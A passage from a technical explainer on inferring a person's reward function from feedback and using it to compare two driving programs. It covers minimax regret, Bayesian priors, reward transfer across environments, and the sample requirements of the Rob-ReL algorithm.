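If the regret is too high, the observer can ask Anna another question. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) argue that questions should be chosen for their effect on the decision. They tested several strategies on one-shot choices. The strategy that reduces uncertainty evenly over all possible preferences has the best theoretical guarantees, but one that concentrates on whatever is relevant to the currently recommended option worked much better in practice.

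The choice of question matters in the example with three objects. After Anna has said that the ball is at least as good as the square, the range is [−0.3, 0.6] and the best random choice has a worst expected loss of 0.2. If the observer then asks her to compare the square with the triangle and she picks the triangle, the range stays the same. The observer has learned something about her reward, but nothing that helps to choose a program. Asking her to compare the ball with the triangle helps whatever she answers. If she picks the ball, the range becomes [0, 0.6] and program 1 is safe. If she picks the triangle, the range becomes [−0.3, 0.3] and the worst expected loss falls to 0.15.

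Regan and Boutilier apply this idea to rewards with questions such as "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?". They suggest turning each question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, because people are bad at putting numbers on their preferences. The observer can stop asking once the regret is tolerable, which may happen while most of the reward function is still unknown.

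### Using a prior

None of the answers so far consider which candidates in the feasible set are more likely. A Bayesian observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and uses the feedback to update it to a posterior. Lazzati and Metelli cite Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as the expected-loss counterpart of their worst-case approach.

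Expected return is linear in the reward, which makes part of the Bayesian calculation very simple. If d¹ and d² are the visit distributions of the two programs in the target environment, then

E[ΔJ(r)] = E[⟨d¹ − d², r⟩] = ⟨d¹ − d², E[r]⟩.

The average difference is therefore the difference under the average reward. To minimise expected squared error, an observer reports this number. To maximise expected return, the observer installs program 1 if the number is positive and program 2 if it is negative. Randomising between the programs lowers the expected return unless the average difference is zero, in which case it has no effect.

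To give a verdict, the observer needs the posterior probability that ΔJ is positive, which depends on the whole distribution and not just the average reward. An average ΔJ of 0.2 could mean that every plausible reward gives about 0.2, or that 90 percent of the probability is on −0.1 and 10 percent is on 2.9. In the second case, the Bayesian installs program 1 although Anna very probably prefers program 2, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

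Suppose that in the three-object example the prior is uniform, so that each object's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With both comparisons, the ball is the best of the three objects. The largest of three independent uniform numbers averages 0.75, and the other two then average half of that, 0.375 each. The posterior mean difference is

0.6 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.375 − 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.225.

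The midpoint is 0.30. It is higher than the posterior mean because it depends only on the two limits, and only one reward (1 for the ball and 0 for the others) reaches the upper limit. Most feasible rewards give a much smaller difference, and the posterior probability of a difference above 0.30 is only 25 percent. If the prior is right, the root-mean-square error is 0.11 for the posterior mean and 0.13 for the midpoint. In the worst case, the posterior mean is wrong by 0.375 and the midpoint by 0.30.

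### Worst case or prior?

The argument for using a prior is that the worst case can depend entirely on preferences nobody has. For example, m may be very negative only because the feasible set includes a driver who loves traffic jams. The midpoint and the minimax-regret probability give that driver as much influence as if half the population shared the preference. In the road experiment, the probability of 0.62 corresponds to a very particular belief, that the difference has a 38 percent chance of being 1.02 and a 62 percent chance of being −0.62. The average difference is then zero, so an observer with this belief would be indifferent between the policies. An observer whose posterior mean was 0.2 would lose about 0.08 per trip by randomising. If a company makes thousands of such choices and its prior matches the people it serves, the Bayesian answers will do better on average.

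However, the feedback can't correct the prior where the prior matters most. All the rewards in the feasible set of a hard comparison predict the same answer, so the answer doesn't change their relative probabilities. The driver recorded only on late trips shows how bad this can be. On trips without hurry, the fast program is better by H if the driver likes speed and worse by H if the driver drove fast only because of being late. If the prior gives an 80 percent probability that the driver likes speed, the posterior mean is 0.6H, and recording another thousand hours of late driving wouldn't change it.

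A uniform prior doesn't solve the problem, because there is more than one uniform prior. If the observer scales the rewards so that the best object, the ball, has a reward of exactly 1, and takes the rewards of the square and the triangle to be uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior mean is 0.30 instead of 0.225. Both priors look neutral and are consistent with both of Anna's answers, and no further hard comparison can show which has the right scale.

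Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they know only that the hidden reward is in the feasible set and have no distribution over it. Regan and Boutilier add that minimax regret bounds the loss, which a Bayesian average doesn't, and is often easier to compute. They also mention that Leonard Savage, who first proposed the criterion, did not endorse it.

Both approaches fail if the assumption behind the feedback is wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider a traveller, Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked the cheapest. Her statement suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while her history suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour, so at least one source is misleading. Every reward has a very low probability under one source or the other, so multiplying the two likelihoods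 in the usual Bayesian way and normalizing may give a meaningless result. In such cases they recommend using a broader distribution that also covers the trade-offs in between.

With a range, it is also possible to ask Alice instead of choosing for her. Suppose one available flight costs \$2 and lasts five hours, and another costs \$6 and lasts two. The cheaper flight is worse by 23 under the first reward and better by 33 under the second. If Alice's true reward is one of these or a weighted average of them, the difference lies in the range [−23, 33]. Booking the cheaper flight could be worse for her by up to 23, and booking the faster one by up to 33, so asking her is probably worth the trouble.

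Some methods lie between a plain average and the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli mention 2020 work by Brown, Niekum and Petrik that replaces the expected loss with a risk measure, which can give bad outcomes extra weight. Regan and Boutilier describe a percentile criterion by Delage and Mannor that can be less pessimistic than maximin, but they object that it isn't fully Bayesian and gives no guarantee. A simpler check is to repeat the calculation with several priors that the observer finds reasonable. If the posterior means run from 0.1 to 0.3, program 1 is better under all of these priors, and the company can install it without settling which prior is right. If they run from −0.1 to 0.3, the decision depends on the choice of prior, which the feedback hasn't tested.

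How far to rely on the prior depends on where it comes from. If the company has good evidence about a thousand other drivers, including how they drive when they aren't late, it knows something about Anna that her own recordings can't show. Ignoring that evidence to get a worst-case guarantee would probably be a mistake. If the prior is uniform only for convenience, the observer should report the range next to the posterior mean, so that the company can see how much of the answer came from Anna's recordings.

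## When the feedback comes from a different environment

Anna's recordings come from Lyon, but the company wants to know which program she would prefer in Marseille. Inferring her preference from these recordings can fail if the target environment contains situations that never occur in the source, as in the example of the late driver. It can also fail even if every state and action in Marseille also occurs in Lyon, and when it does, more recordings from Lyon won't help.

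### The same turns, different roads

Suppose a trip has two steps. At the first, the driver turns left or right. At the second, the driver follows the road and has no choice to make. In Lyon, turning left leads to a waterside road and turning right leads to a tunnel. In Marseille it is the other way round. Program 1 always turns left and program 2 always turns right. The reward has four entries (left, right, waterside, tunnel), each between 0 and 1.

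Two candidate rewards illustrate the problem. The "waterside reward" is 0.6 for being on the waterside road and 0 otherwise. The "left-turn reward" is 0.6 for turning left and 0 otherwise.

| | Lyon | Marseille |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | left, waterside | left, tunnel |
| Program 2 | right, tunnel | right, waterside |
| ΔJ under the waterside reward | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| ΔJ under the left-turn reward | 0.6 | 0.6 |

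In Lyon, a driver reaches the water exactly when she turns left, so both rewards give every trip the same total. Recordings and comparisons of complete Lyon trips can't distinguish them. Even a list of Anna's exact total for every trip would fit both.

To find the full range for Marseille, let c be the reward for left minus the reward for right, and w the reward for waterside minus the reward for tunnel. The return difference is c + w in Lyon and c − w in Marseille. Suppose the feedback determines that the Lyon difference is exactly 0.6, as unlimited recordings of a maximum-causal-entropy driver with a known β would. Then w = 0.6 − c, and the Marseille difference is 2c − 0.6. Since c and w both lie between −1 and 1, c can range from −0.4 to 1, and the Marseille difference from −1.4 to 1.4.

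So the observer knows the exact answer for Lyon but can't even guess the sign for Marseille, that is, which program Anna prefers there. Without feedback, the range for Marseille would have been [−2, 2], and the feedback has only ruled out some extreme values at both ends.

A different result in Lyon would not have helped either. If the Lyon difference is a positive number D, the Marseille range is [−(2 − D), 2 − D], which is symmetric around zero. If D = 2, Anna must like turning left and driving by the water as much as the model allows, and she is indifferent in Marseille.

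Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the practical consequence with the example of baking a cake in a particular kitchen. Any reward that produces the right behaviour is enough if the agent will only ever bake there. But if it will work somewhere else, the candidates have to include the true reward, because rewards that produce identical behaviour in training may produce different behaviour in a new environment.

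### The shaping term

The left-turn reward is the waterside reward with the payment moved forward: the driver gets 0.6 for the action that leads to the water and gives back 0.6 on arrival. The general version of this move is called shaping. A shaping function φ assigns a number φₕ(s) to every state at every step, and is zero after the last step. Write Pφ for the average value of φ at the next step, given the current state and action, when the transition probabilities are P. The observer can then take any reward r and replace it with

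r + P_source φ − φ.

The reward for each action has the expected φ of the next state added and the φ of the current state subtracted. In the source environment, these terms cancel when the observer compares two policies, just as the free state values of a maximum-causal-entropy driver did.

In the target environment, the same replacement changes the return difference by ⟨d₁ − d₂, P_source φ − φ⟩, where d₁ and d₂ are the visit distributions of the two programs there. If the replacement had used the target's own transition probabilities, everything would have cancelled in the target instead:

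⟨d₁ − d₂, P_target φ − φ⟩ = 0.

Subtracting this from the change leaves

change in ΔJ = ⟨d₁ − d₂, (P_source − P_target) φ⟩.

In the turning example, φ is 0.6 on the waterside road and 0 everywhere else. After a left turn, the average next φ is 0.6 in Lyon and 0 in Marseille. After a right turn, it is 0 in Lyon and 0.6 in Marseille. Program 1 therefore gains 0.6 and program 2 loses 0.6, which moves the difference from −0.6 to 0.6, as in the table.

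This differs slightly from the potential shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, where the bonus depends on the state the driver actually reaches and cancels along every trip, in any city. The harmful version first averages over the next state, which builds Lyon's traffic into the reward. Skalse and Abate point out that this version remains possible, for any φ, when the reward may depend only on the state and action.

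The formula also shows that a change in transition probabilities matters only for states and actions that one program meets more often than the other. Marseille's roundabouts can work completely differently from Lyon's if neither program uses them, or if both use them equally. Skalse and Abate add that a change in where trips start is harmless too, provided the feedback covers the new starting state, because both programs share that state and the shaping still cancels.

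The jam example from earlier shows how the damage grows. In Lyon, overtaking leads into a jam with probability 0.4. Suppose Anna drives there as a maximum-causal-entropy driver with a known β, so that the observer knows her reward except for φ. Let the probability of a jam after overtaking be q in Marseille, with everything else unchanged. The change in ΔJ is then

(q − 0.4) × (φ(clear) − φ(jam)),

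with both values of φ taken at the second step. All the rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, and with the numbers in Anna's reward table this keeps φ(clear) − φ(jam) between −0.4 and 1.1.

| Chance of a jam after overtaking in Marseille | True ΔJ | Range from Lyon feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (as in Lyon) | 0.17 | [0.17, 0.17] |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | [0.07, 0.22] |
| 0.9 | −0.13 | [−0.33, 0.42] |

As q rises from 0.4, the observer can tell that Anna prefers program 1 until q reaches 0.57. Beyond that, the range of possible return differences includes both positive and negative values. To calculate these ranges, the observer uses Lyon's transition probabilities in the constraints and Marseille's in the return difference.

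*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves something similar for optimal policies. It assumes a discounted setting and a demonstrator who adds some randomness to her behaviour, as a maximum-causal-entropy driver does. If a learned reward explains one such demonstrator well, planning with that reward also works well in environments close enough to hers. The bound on the loss grows with the distance between the environments, and better data cannot reduce it to zero because the shaping remains.

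An observer who has to choose a program and can't get more feedback can reasonably average over the rewards that are still feasible, as Lazzati and Metelli do with reward centroids, but averaging adds no information about Anna. A centroid is the average of a set of rewards, and its return difference is the average difference over the set. In the heavy-traffic case, with q = 0.9, giving every feasible reward equal weight yields a difference of about 0.06, close to the midpoint of 0.05. Both values favour program 1, while Anna prefers program 2 by 0.13.

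### Rewards that depend on the next state

The results so far assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state, so that overtaking can earn one amount if the road stays clear and another if it jams. They prove that transfer can then fail much more badly. For any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any list of numbers, one for each state and action, there is a reward that looks the same as the true one in the source, but whose average over next states in the target equals the listed number wherever the transition probabilities differ.

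The proof requires solving two equations. Suppose that overtaking earns x if the road stays clear and y if it jams. In Lyon, where the chance of a jam is 0.4, the observer knows only the average, 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.8. In Marseille, where the chance is 0.5, the average is 0.5x + 0.5y. For any number L, the values x = 4 − 4L and y = 6L − 4 make the Marseille average equal L while keeping the Lyon average at 0.8. For example, L = 0 gives x = 4 and y = −4, and L = −10 gives x = 44 and y = −64. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

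Skalse and Abate (2024) restate the problem using a distance between rewards that is at most 1. They prove that if the transition probabilities differ by any amount, even for just one state and action, some rewards that explain the data are a distance of 1 apart in the target environment. They prove the same for a change in the discount rate, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

Despite these theorems, feedback can still transfer between cities that differ slightly. The smaller the difference in probabilities, the larger the rewards have to be to ruin the transfer. Here all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a Lyon average of 0.8 keeps the Marseille average for overtaking between 0.75 and 0.83. The theorems are a more serious problem for an observer who doesn't know how large the rewards can be.

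Lazzati and Metelli avoid this case by defining a single reward on states, actions and steps, and using it in every environment. This assumption fits Anna if she dislikes being in jams, since a jam is a state, but not if she minds a jam only when she has just overtaken ten cars to get there. The observer can fix this by adding "has just overtaken" to the state. Skalse and colleagues note that this is always possible in theory, but that the data may not record the extra information.

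### Feedback from a second source environment

Suppose Anna has also driven in Nice and Toulon. In Nice, the turns lead where they do in Lyon 95 percent of the time and are swapped otherwise, so the return difference there is c + 0.9w. In Toulon, they lead where they do in Marseille 90 percent of the time, so the difference is c − 0.8w. The Lyon difference and the difference from either of these cities give two equations in the two unknowns c and w. If the differences are exact, the observer can solve the equations and work out which policy the reward prefers in Marseille.

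With small errors, only Toulon is any use. Solving the equations gives

Marseille = 1.11 × Toulon − 0.11 × Lyon, or

Marseille = 20 × Nice − 19 × Lyon.

If Anna's true reward is the waterside reward and each measured difference can be off by up to 0.05, Lyon and Toulon together put the Marseille difference between −0.66 and −0.54. Lyon and Nice together leave it between −1.41 and 1.35, about as wide as the range from Lyon alone, because Nice is too similar to Lyon to separate Anna's liking for the water from her liking for left turns.

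Skalse and colleagues credit Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with observing that behaviour from several tasks narrows down the reward. Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave an exact condition under which the behaviour of two demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments determines that reward up to an added constant. Each environment allows |S| independent shaping changes, where |S| is the number of states. Adding a constant to every reward is a shaping change in both environments, so together they allow at most 2|S| − 1. The condition is met when they reach that maximum, because the constant is then the only shaping change they share. This remaining constant cancels in any comparison of two policies.

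Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is not enough with finite data. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the demonstrator's reward is 1 in state 1. Her actions have no effect on the next state in one source environment and almost none in the other. The condition holds, but her behaviour reveals little about which state she wants. It is nearly optimal in both environments even for the opposite reward, which is −1 in state 1. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, a policy that is optimal for the opposite reward performs very badly under her real one.

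They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping changes of each environment form a flat space inside the space of all rewards. Leaving aside the constant that the spaces always share, the second principal angle, θ, is the smallest angle between them. If the learned reward makes both demonstrators optimal to within e, then planning with it loses at most

e / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

in any environment, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The guarantee requires demonstrators whose randomness keeps every action in use, and a minimum probability of visiting each state. It also requires both demonstrators to have the same reward. If Anna commutes in Lyon and is on holiday in Toulon, the observer would have to put the purpose of the trip into the state.

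The constants make the bound hard to use. For maximum causal entropy, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, a largest reward of 1 and a noise weight of 1, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and that their conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. In their experiment, two demonstrators crossed a simulated grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. With stronger winds, the two environments differed more and the learned reward worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but shifted controls. So the angle seems to be a good guide for choosing the second environment, even if the bound is very loose.

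Comparing two fixed programs also requires less than the full condition, because the observer only has to identify the weighted sum ⟨d₁ − d₂, r⟩, not the whole reward. The source feedback is sufficient if this sum is a combination of return differences that the feedback has fixed, as Marseille is of Lyon and Toulon. The size of the weights in that combination shows how much the errors will grow.

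Adding more kinds of feedback from Lyon helps much less than adding feedback from a second city. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback reduces the ambiguity about the reward if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. But they find that, within one environment, most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities.

### Restricting what the reward can depend on

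If Anna's reward depends only on the state, turning left and turning right earn the same reward. Then c = 0, the Lyon feedback gives w = 0.6, and the Marseille difference is exactly −0.6. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite Amin and colleagues for the restriction to state-only rewards. *Learning robust rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) bases a well-known learning algorithm on the same restriction.

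Restricting rewards to depend only on the state helps only if actions make enough difference in the source environment. In the two-state counterexample, the true reward and its opposite both depend only on the state, so the restriction would not have ruled out either one. It would also fail to help in Lyon if each turn led to the waterside road half the time. Whenever the expected φ of the next state is the same for every action, shaping can't be detected from source feedback, and a state-only reward remains state-only after shaping.

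The larger risk is that the assumption is false. If Anna actually has the left-turn reward, perhaps because she finds traffic easier to see on that side, the observer will report −0.6 with no uncertainty when the true value is 0.6, and nothing in the Lyon feedback would reveal the mistake.

Sometimes the data can show that a reward isn't state-only. At the last step of a trip, actions have no further consequences, so a maximum-causal-entropy driver with a state-only reward would choose among them at random. In the jam example, Anna overtakes on a clear road 73 percent of the time at the last step when β is 0.2, which rules out a state-only reward. This check isn't possible in the turning example because the last step offers no choice.

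A weaker restriction is often easier to defend. The observer might accept that Anna cares a little about turning, so c lies between −k and k for some small k. The Marseille range is then [−0.6 − 2k, −0.6 + 2k], and program 2 remains better for any k below 0.3. The company can more easily judge whether a limit of 0.3 is believable than whether the reward depends on states alone.

Another possible restriction is that the reward doesn't change from step to step. In the jam example, a clear road occurs at both steps. If overtaking and keeping lane must each have the same reward at both, φ(clear) must equal φ(jam). The shaping term is then zero, and the observer recovers the true difference of −0.13 even in heavy traffic. The restriction doesn't help in the turning example, because no state there occurs at both steps.

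### Choosing questions for the target

The most direct remedy is to ask Anna about Marseille. A simulator can show her two trips, one that turns left into the tunnel and one that turns right to the waterside road. If she answers many such questions and the noise level of her answers is known, they give c − w. This works whenever someone can produce realistic target trips and she can judge them. In the turning example, it makes the Lyon recordings unnecessary.

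Short clips can help even if the observer has only Lyon footage. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments, down to a single step, determine every reward except those of impossible transitions, whereas comparisons of complete trips leave shaping undetermined. In the turning example, comparing a clip of the waterside road with a clip of the tunnel determines w, and w and the Lyon difference together determine c.

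A clip of the turn alone is less reliable. Knox and colleagues' experiment with the delivery game suggests that people judge a clip partly by where it is heading. If Anna sees a left turn in Lyon and thinks of the water ahead, her answer again reflects c + w, and the observer will mistake it for c. Clips from the end of a trip avoid this because nothing follows them.

Questions about the target are often possible but take too many resources, so the observer has to choose questions about the source that are informative about the target. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The standard approach is to choose the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. This gives equal weight to all parameters, including those that hardly matter in the target. Their method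 instead uses a measure of how well two rewards agree, which the designer can evaluate on trips from the target. For each possible question and answer, it estimates how well two rewards drawn at random from the updated posterior would agree, then selects the question with the highest expected agreement. Once all plausible rewards agree on the target, further questions bring no benefit.

A natural measure of how well two rewards agree about two fixed policies is the negative squared difference between their values of ΔJ, the difference between the policies' returns in the target environment. For two random draws from the posterior, the average squared difference is twice the posterior variance of ΔJ. The method would then select the question expected to reduce that variance most, and anything that affects both returns equally would not influence the choice.

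Ellis and colleagues tested their method in three settings:

- In a synthetic test, each trip had 15 features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. In the target, 10 of the features followed a different distribution from the source.
- In a robotics simulation, an arm had to learn where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The questions showed one model of arm, and the reward was for another.
- In a text task, the questions compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, and the learned standard of writing had to apply to a philosophy forum.

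Choosing questions for the target environment worked better than the standard approach in all three tasks, on every measure of agreement the researchers reported. In the text task, however, the version built to maximize one measure did worse on that measure than a version built for another. The researchers suspect this may be because questions were chosen one at a time. The results therefore seem to support the method over the standard approach more strongly than they support any advice about which measure to use.

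All the answers in these tests came from a simulated person who followed the same choice rule that the method assumed, with the noise set so that about 95 percent of answers matched the true reward. The gains would probably be less consistent with real people. The method also had source questions that could distinguish the rewards that mattered in the target, and careful selection can't make up for a lack of such questions. If the observer in the turning example can only ask about complete Lyon trips, every question measures c + w, so the best choice of question leaves the Marseille range as wide as the worst choice does.

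## Working from finite data

The calculations so far used exact visit distributions and transition probabilities. A real observer has to estimate these from a limited number of recorded trips, and the errors carry over into m and M. Lazzati and Metelli designed their algorithm, Rob-ReL, for this setting. It replaces every unknown quantity with an estimate, then searches for the rewards with the smallest and largest return difference by adjusting a candidate reward in small steps.

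### What the observer has to estimate

| Quantity | Why it matters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Visit distributions of programs 1 and 2 in Marseille | they determine the return difference | recorded trips of both programs |
| Visit distribution of each demonstrator | it gives her own expected return | her recorded trips |
| Visit distributions of any two policies that Anna compared | they determine the condition on r | recorded trips of both policies |
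| Transition probabilities wherever a demonstrator drove | they determine J*(r), the best possible return | free exploration of that environment |

A comparison of two recorded trips requires no estimate, because the visit distribution of a single trip consists of known ones and zeros.

Rob-ReL estimates visit distributions by counting. If program 1 overtakes in a jam at the second step in 412 of 1,000 recorded trips, the estimate for that entry is 0.412. Multiplying each estimated entry by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the average total reward of the recorded trips, so the observer can use the same recordings for every candidate reward function.

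Recordings of Anna aren't enough to find J*(r). In the Lyon example she always overtakes, so her trips don't show what happens after keeping lane, and under some candidate rewards the best policy keeps its lane. Someone therefore has to drive in Lyon, or in an accurate simulator, and try the actions that Anna avoids. Rob-ReL uses RF-Express for this, an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues for reward-free exploration. RF-Express explores without a reward to maximize and collects enough data for the observer to calculate J*(r) accurately for any reward later.

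If nobody can explore Lyon, the observer can still compare Anna with the policies whose results are in the data. Using only those policies drops some of the conditions on r, so the range gets wider, but r* stays in the feasible set.

### If neither program has driven in Marseille

Rob-ReL needs no model of Marseille, because recordings of the two programs there already reflect the local traffic. But a company that is still deciding which program to install may have no such recordings. The most direct solution is to run both programs there, but this requires real trips and may be unsafe.

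Simulated trips are easy to generate, but running more of them doesn't reduce the simulator's errors. Suppose that for every state and action the simulator assigns 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next state. With a horizon of 5, a mistake at the first step can affect four later steps, one at the second step can affect three, and so on. Each program's return can then be wrong by up to 0.01 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.1, and the difference between the two returns by up to 0.2.

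The observer can also reweight trips that some other driver made in Marseille. For each action on a trip, the observer divides the probability that the program would take it by the probability that the driver would. The product of these ratios is the weight of the whole trip. The transition probabilities cancel because both drive in the same city. Trips from Lyon are harder to use because the observer would need the transition probabilities of both cities. The method fails if the program takes some action that the driver never takes.

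Even without such gaps, reweighting can discard most of the data. On Lazzati and Metelli's toy road, with three actions and five steps, a driver who acts at random steers right at every step on only one trip in 3⁵ = 243. When the observer evaluates a policy that always steers right, those trips get a weight of 243 and all others get 0, so the observer needs about 243,000 trips to obtain 1,000 useful ones. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the variance of such estimates grows with a measure of how much the two distributions over trips differ, and that it can easily become infinite when actions are continuous. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), combining the weights with a learned model of the reward helps, but the variance remains high if the policies are very different. Capping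 the weights reduces the variance further but introduces bias.

Running the program itself isn't always the most efficient choice either. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier results in which running a well-designed substitute policy gave lower-variance estimates than running the policy under evaluation. For example, if a program's return depends mainly on rare jams, a policy that gets into jams more often can provide more information per trip. But the best substitute depends on the reward, so one that suits one candidate for r* may be poor for another.

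### Rob-ReL's guarantee

The observer chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rob-ReL's estimate of the return difference is wrong by at most (M − m)/2 + ε, and the half-width it reports is within ε of the true half-width (M − m)/2. More data reduces only ε, so the (M − m)/2 term remains until Anna gives more feedback.

The number of recorded trips required for each policy is at most of the order

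SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) × log(1/δ),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The slack ξ is a margin by which at least one reward meets all the conditions at once. Halving either ε or ξ quadruples the number of trips, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 32. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison, since reducing δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent only slightly more than doubles the number. For the exploration of each demonstrator's environment, S + log(1/δ) replaces log(1/δ), which makes it about five times as expensive on the toy road at δ = 5 percent.

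On the toy road (S = 12, A = 3, H = 5) with ε = ξ = 0.1, SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) is about 1.1 billion trips, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

If the observer knew Anna's reward, they could estimate each program's return much more easily, by averaging recorded totals between 0 and 5. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value. With about 22,000 trips per program, both averages are within 0.05 of the true returns with 95 percent confidence, so the estimated difference is within 0.1 of the true difference. Rob-ReL's figure is about 50,000 times larger.

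Part of the gap arises because the reward isn't fixed in advance. The observer searches for the reward with the largest estimated difference, which tends to select rewards for which chance errors in the counts are large. The counts therefore have to be accurate for all rewards at once, which multiplies the bound by SAH and gives SAH³/ε², or 450,000 trips. If Anna gives only comparisons of recorded trips, no further trips are needed, because the conditions on r are then exact.

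The remaining factor, (H/ξ)² = 2,500, comes from errors in the conditions themselves. Suppose Anna prefers policy B to policy A, and A meets 0.02 more balls per trip than B and 0.02 fewer squares. Her answer means she values the square at least as much as the ball. If counting errors change these differences to 0.01 and 0.03, the observer concludes only that she values the ball at most three times as much as the square. If program 1 meets one more ball per trip in Marseille than program 2 and one fewer square, the upper limit M then rises from 0 to 0.67. Two errors of 0.01 cause an error of 0.67 because A and B are almost the same. No reward can satisfy Anna's comparison by more than 0.02, so ξ is at most 0.02 here, and the bound has to allow for such cases.

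An upper bound gives a number of trips that is enough for every problem of a given size, including the most unfavourable one, so a particular problem may need fewer. On the toy road, when only recorded trips are compared, directly bounding the counting error at each step shows that about 190,000 trips per program are enough, constants included. Omitting constants can also make a bound look smaller than it is. Lazzati and Metelli's proof requires errors below ξε/(10H) in the estimated returns, and the 10 alone multiplies the 1.1 billion by 100.

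Lazzati and Metelli's road experiment used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it doesn't show how many trips are enough in practice. It does show how loose the companion bound on computing steps can be. For six pieces of feedback, as in the experiment, and ε = ξ = 0.1, that bound is about 26 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. The experiment used 1,200 steps, which took a few seconds on a laptop, and its results were close to those of a direct search over a grid of rewards. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment's reward had only three free numbers and the slack may have been larger than 0.1.

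The observer can judge the accuracy of a particular answer by resampling the recorded trips with replacement and recalculating m and M each time. If these limits move by 0.02, there are probably enough trips, even if the theorem requires more. If they move by 0.5, the observer needs more data or more slack.

It is harder to justify a verdict on which program is better than an estimate of the difference between them. The theorem allows either limit to be off by as much as 2ε. With near-optimal demonstrations and hard comparisons, the all-zero reward keeps m at or below zero, so even a calculated m of exactly zero guarantees only that program 1 is at most 2ε worse than program 2. That is usually enough to decide which program to install.

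### When there is no slack

The guarantee depends on Slater's condition from optimisation theory. There must be a reward between 0 and 1 that satisfies every comparison with a margin of at least ξ > 0 and keeps each demonstrator's shortfall at least ξ below the permitted t. A shortfall can't be negative, so ξ can't exceed t. If the observer assumes that Anna is exactly optimal, t is zero and the condition fails.

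For example, suppose Anna is optimal in Lyon and always overtakes. Exploration data give an estimate of 0.400 for the probability of a jam after overtaking, but her own recordings happen to give 0.403. According to these estimates, she does slightly worse than her own policy should. With t = 0, the observer rejects every reward that values overtaking more on a clear road than in a jam at the second step, and r* may well be one of them.

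A tolerance of 0.003 would cover this error. In general, the observer should set t above the likely estimation error, even for a demonstrator who seems perfect. A larger t permits a larger ξ, which reduces the number of trips in the bound. But a larger t also widens the range, and further recordings won't narrow it again. Alternatively, the observer can estimate only Anna's policy from her recordings and calculate her visit distribution with the transition probabilities from exploration. Errors about the traffic then affect both her return and J*(r), and largely cancel.

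No reward can satisfy all of Anna's answers with slack if they contradict each other, which also happens when she reverses a choice from one day to the next or her preferences form a cycle. The observer can then allow the rejected option to be better by up to some tolerance. In their road experiment, Lazzati and Metelli gave the demonstrator a tolerance of 1 and also attached thresholds to the comparisons, apparently for the same purpose. If the answers are compatible only with a large tolerance, the assumption that Anna compares total rewards is probably wrong.

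The observer can instead treat the contradictions as noise and ask the same question many times. The condition on r is then an equation, which also has no slack, but sampling error turns it into an interval. If Anna picks trip A in 45 of 100 answers and the noise level is 1, the 95 percent interval for the difference in total reward runs from about −0.61 to 0.19. If she picks it in 4,500 of 10,000 answers, far more than she would be willing to give, the interval runs from −0.24 to −0.16.

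### Estimating the difference directly

The figure of 22,000 trips comes from estimating each return separately to within 0.05. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between the returns reduces it to about 9,200 per program, because two independent averages are unlikely to both have large errors in opposite directions. If the programs behave similarly, the observer can use even fewer trips.

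Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, studied this for recommendation systems, where a company wants to know whether a new policy improves on the current one. The data come from a third policy that acts partly at random. To estimate the difference, they multiply each observed reward by

(π₁(a | x) − π₂(a | x))/π₀(a | x),

where x is the situation, a is the recorded action and π₀ is the policy that collected the data. Whenever both policies would take a with the same probability, the weight is zero. The variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the variances of the two estimated returns minus twice their covariance, so a positive covariance reduces it.

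For example, suppose there are two actions, the recorded policy picks each half the time, every action earns 0.5, and two programs agree in 95 percent of situations. With a separate dataset for each program, the variance of the difference is 0.5 divided by the number of data points in each set. With one shared dataset, the situations where the programs agree drop out, and the variance is 0.05 divided by the number of data points. The shared dataset therefore needs only a tenth as many data points as each separate dataset to give the same precision.

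Subtracting a constant from every reward reduces the variance further. The weights for the difference average zero, so the constant doesn't change the expected result. In the example, subtracting 0.5 removes all the variance. Jeunen and Ustimenko derive the best constant in general, and in their simulations the version that uses it had the smallest error and the narrowest confidence intervals. Without the constant, estimating the difference directly narrows the intervals but gives the same estimate as evaluating each policy on the shared data and subtracting.

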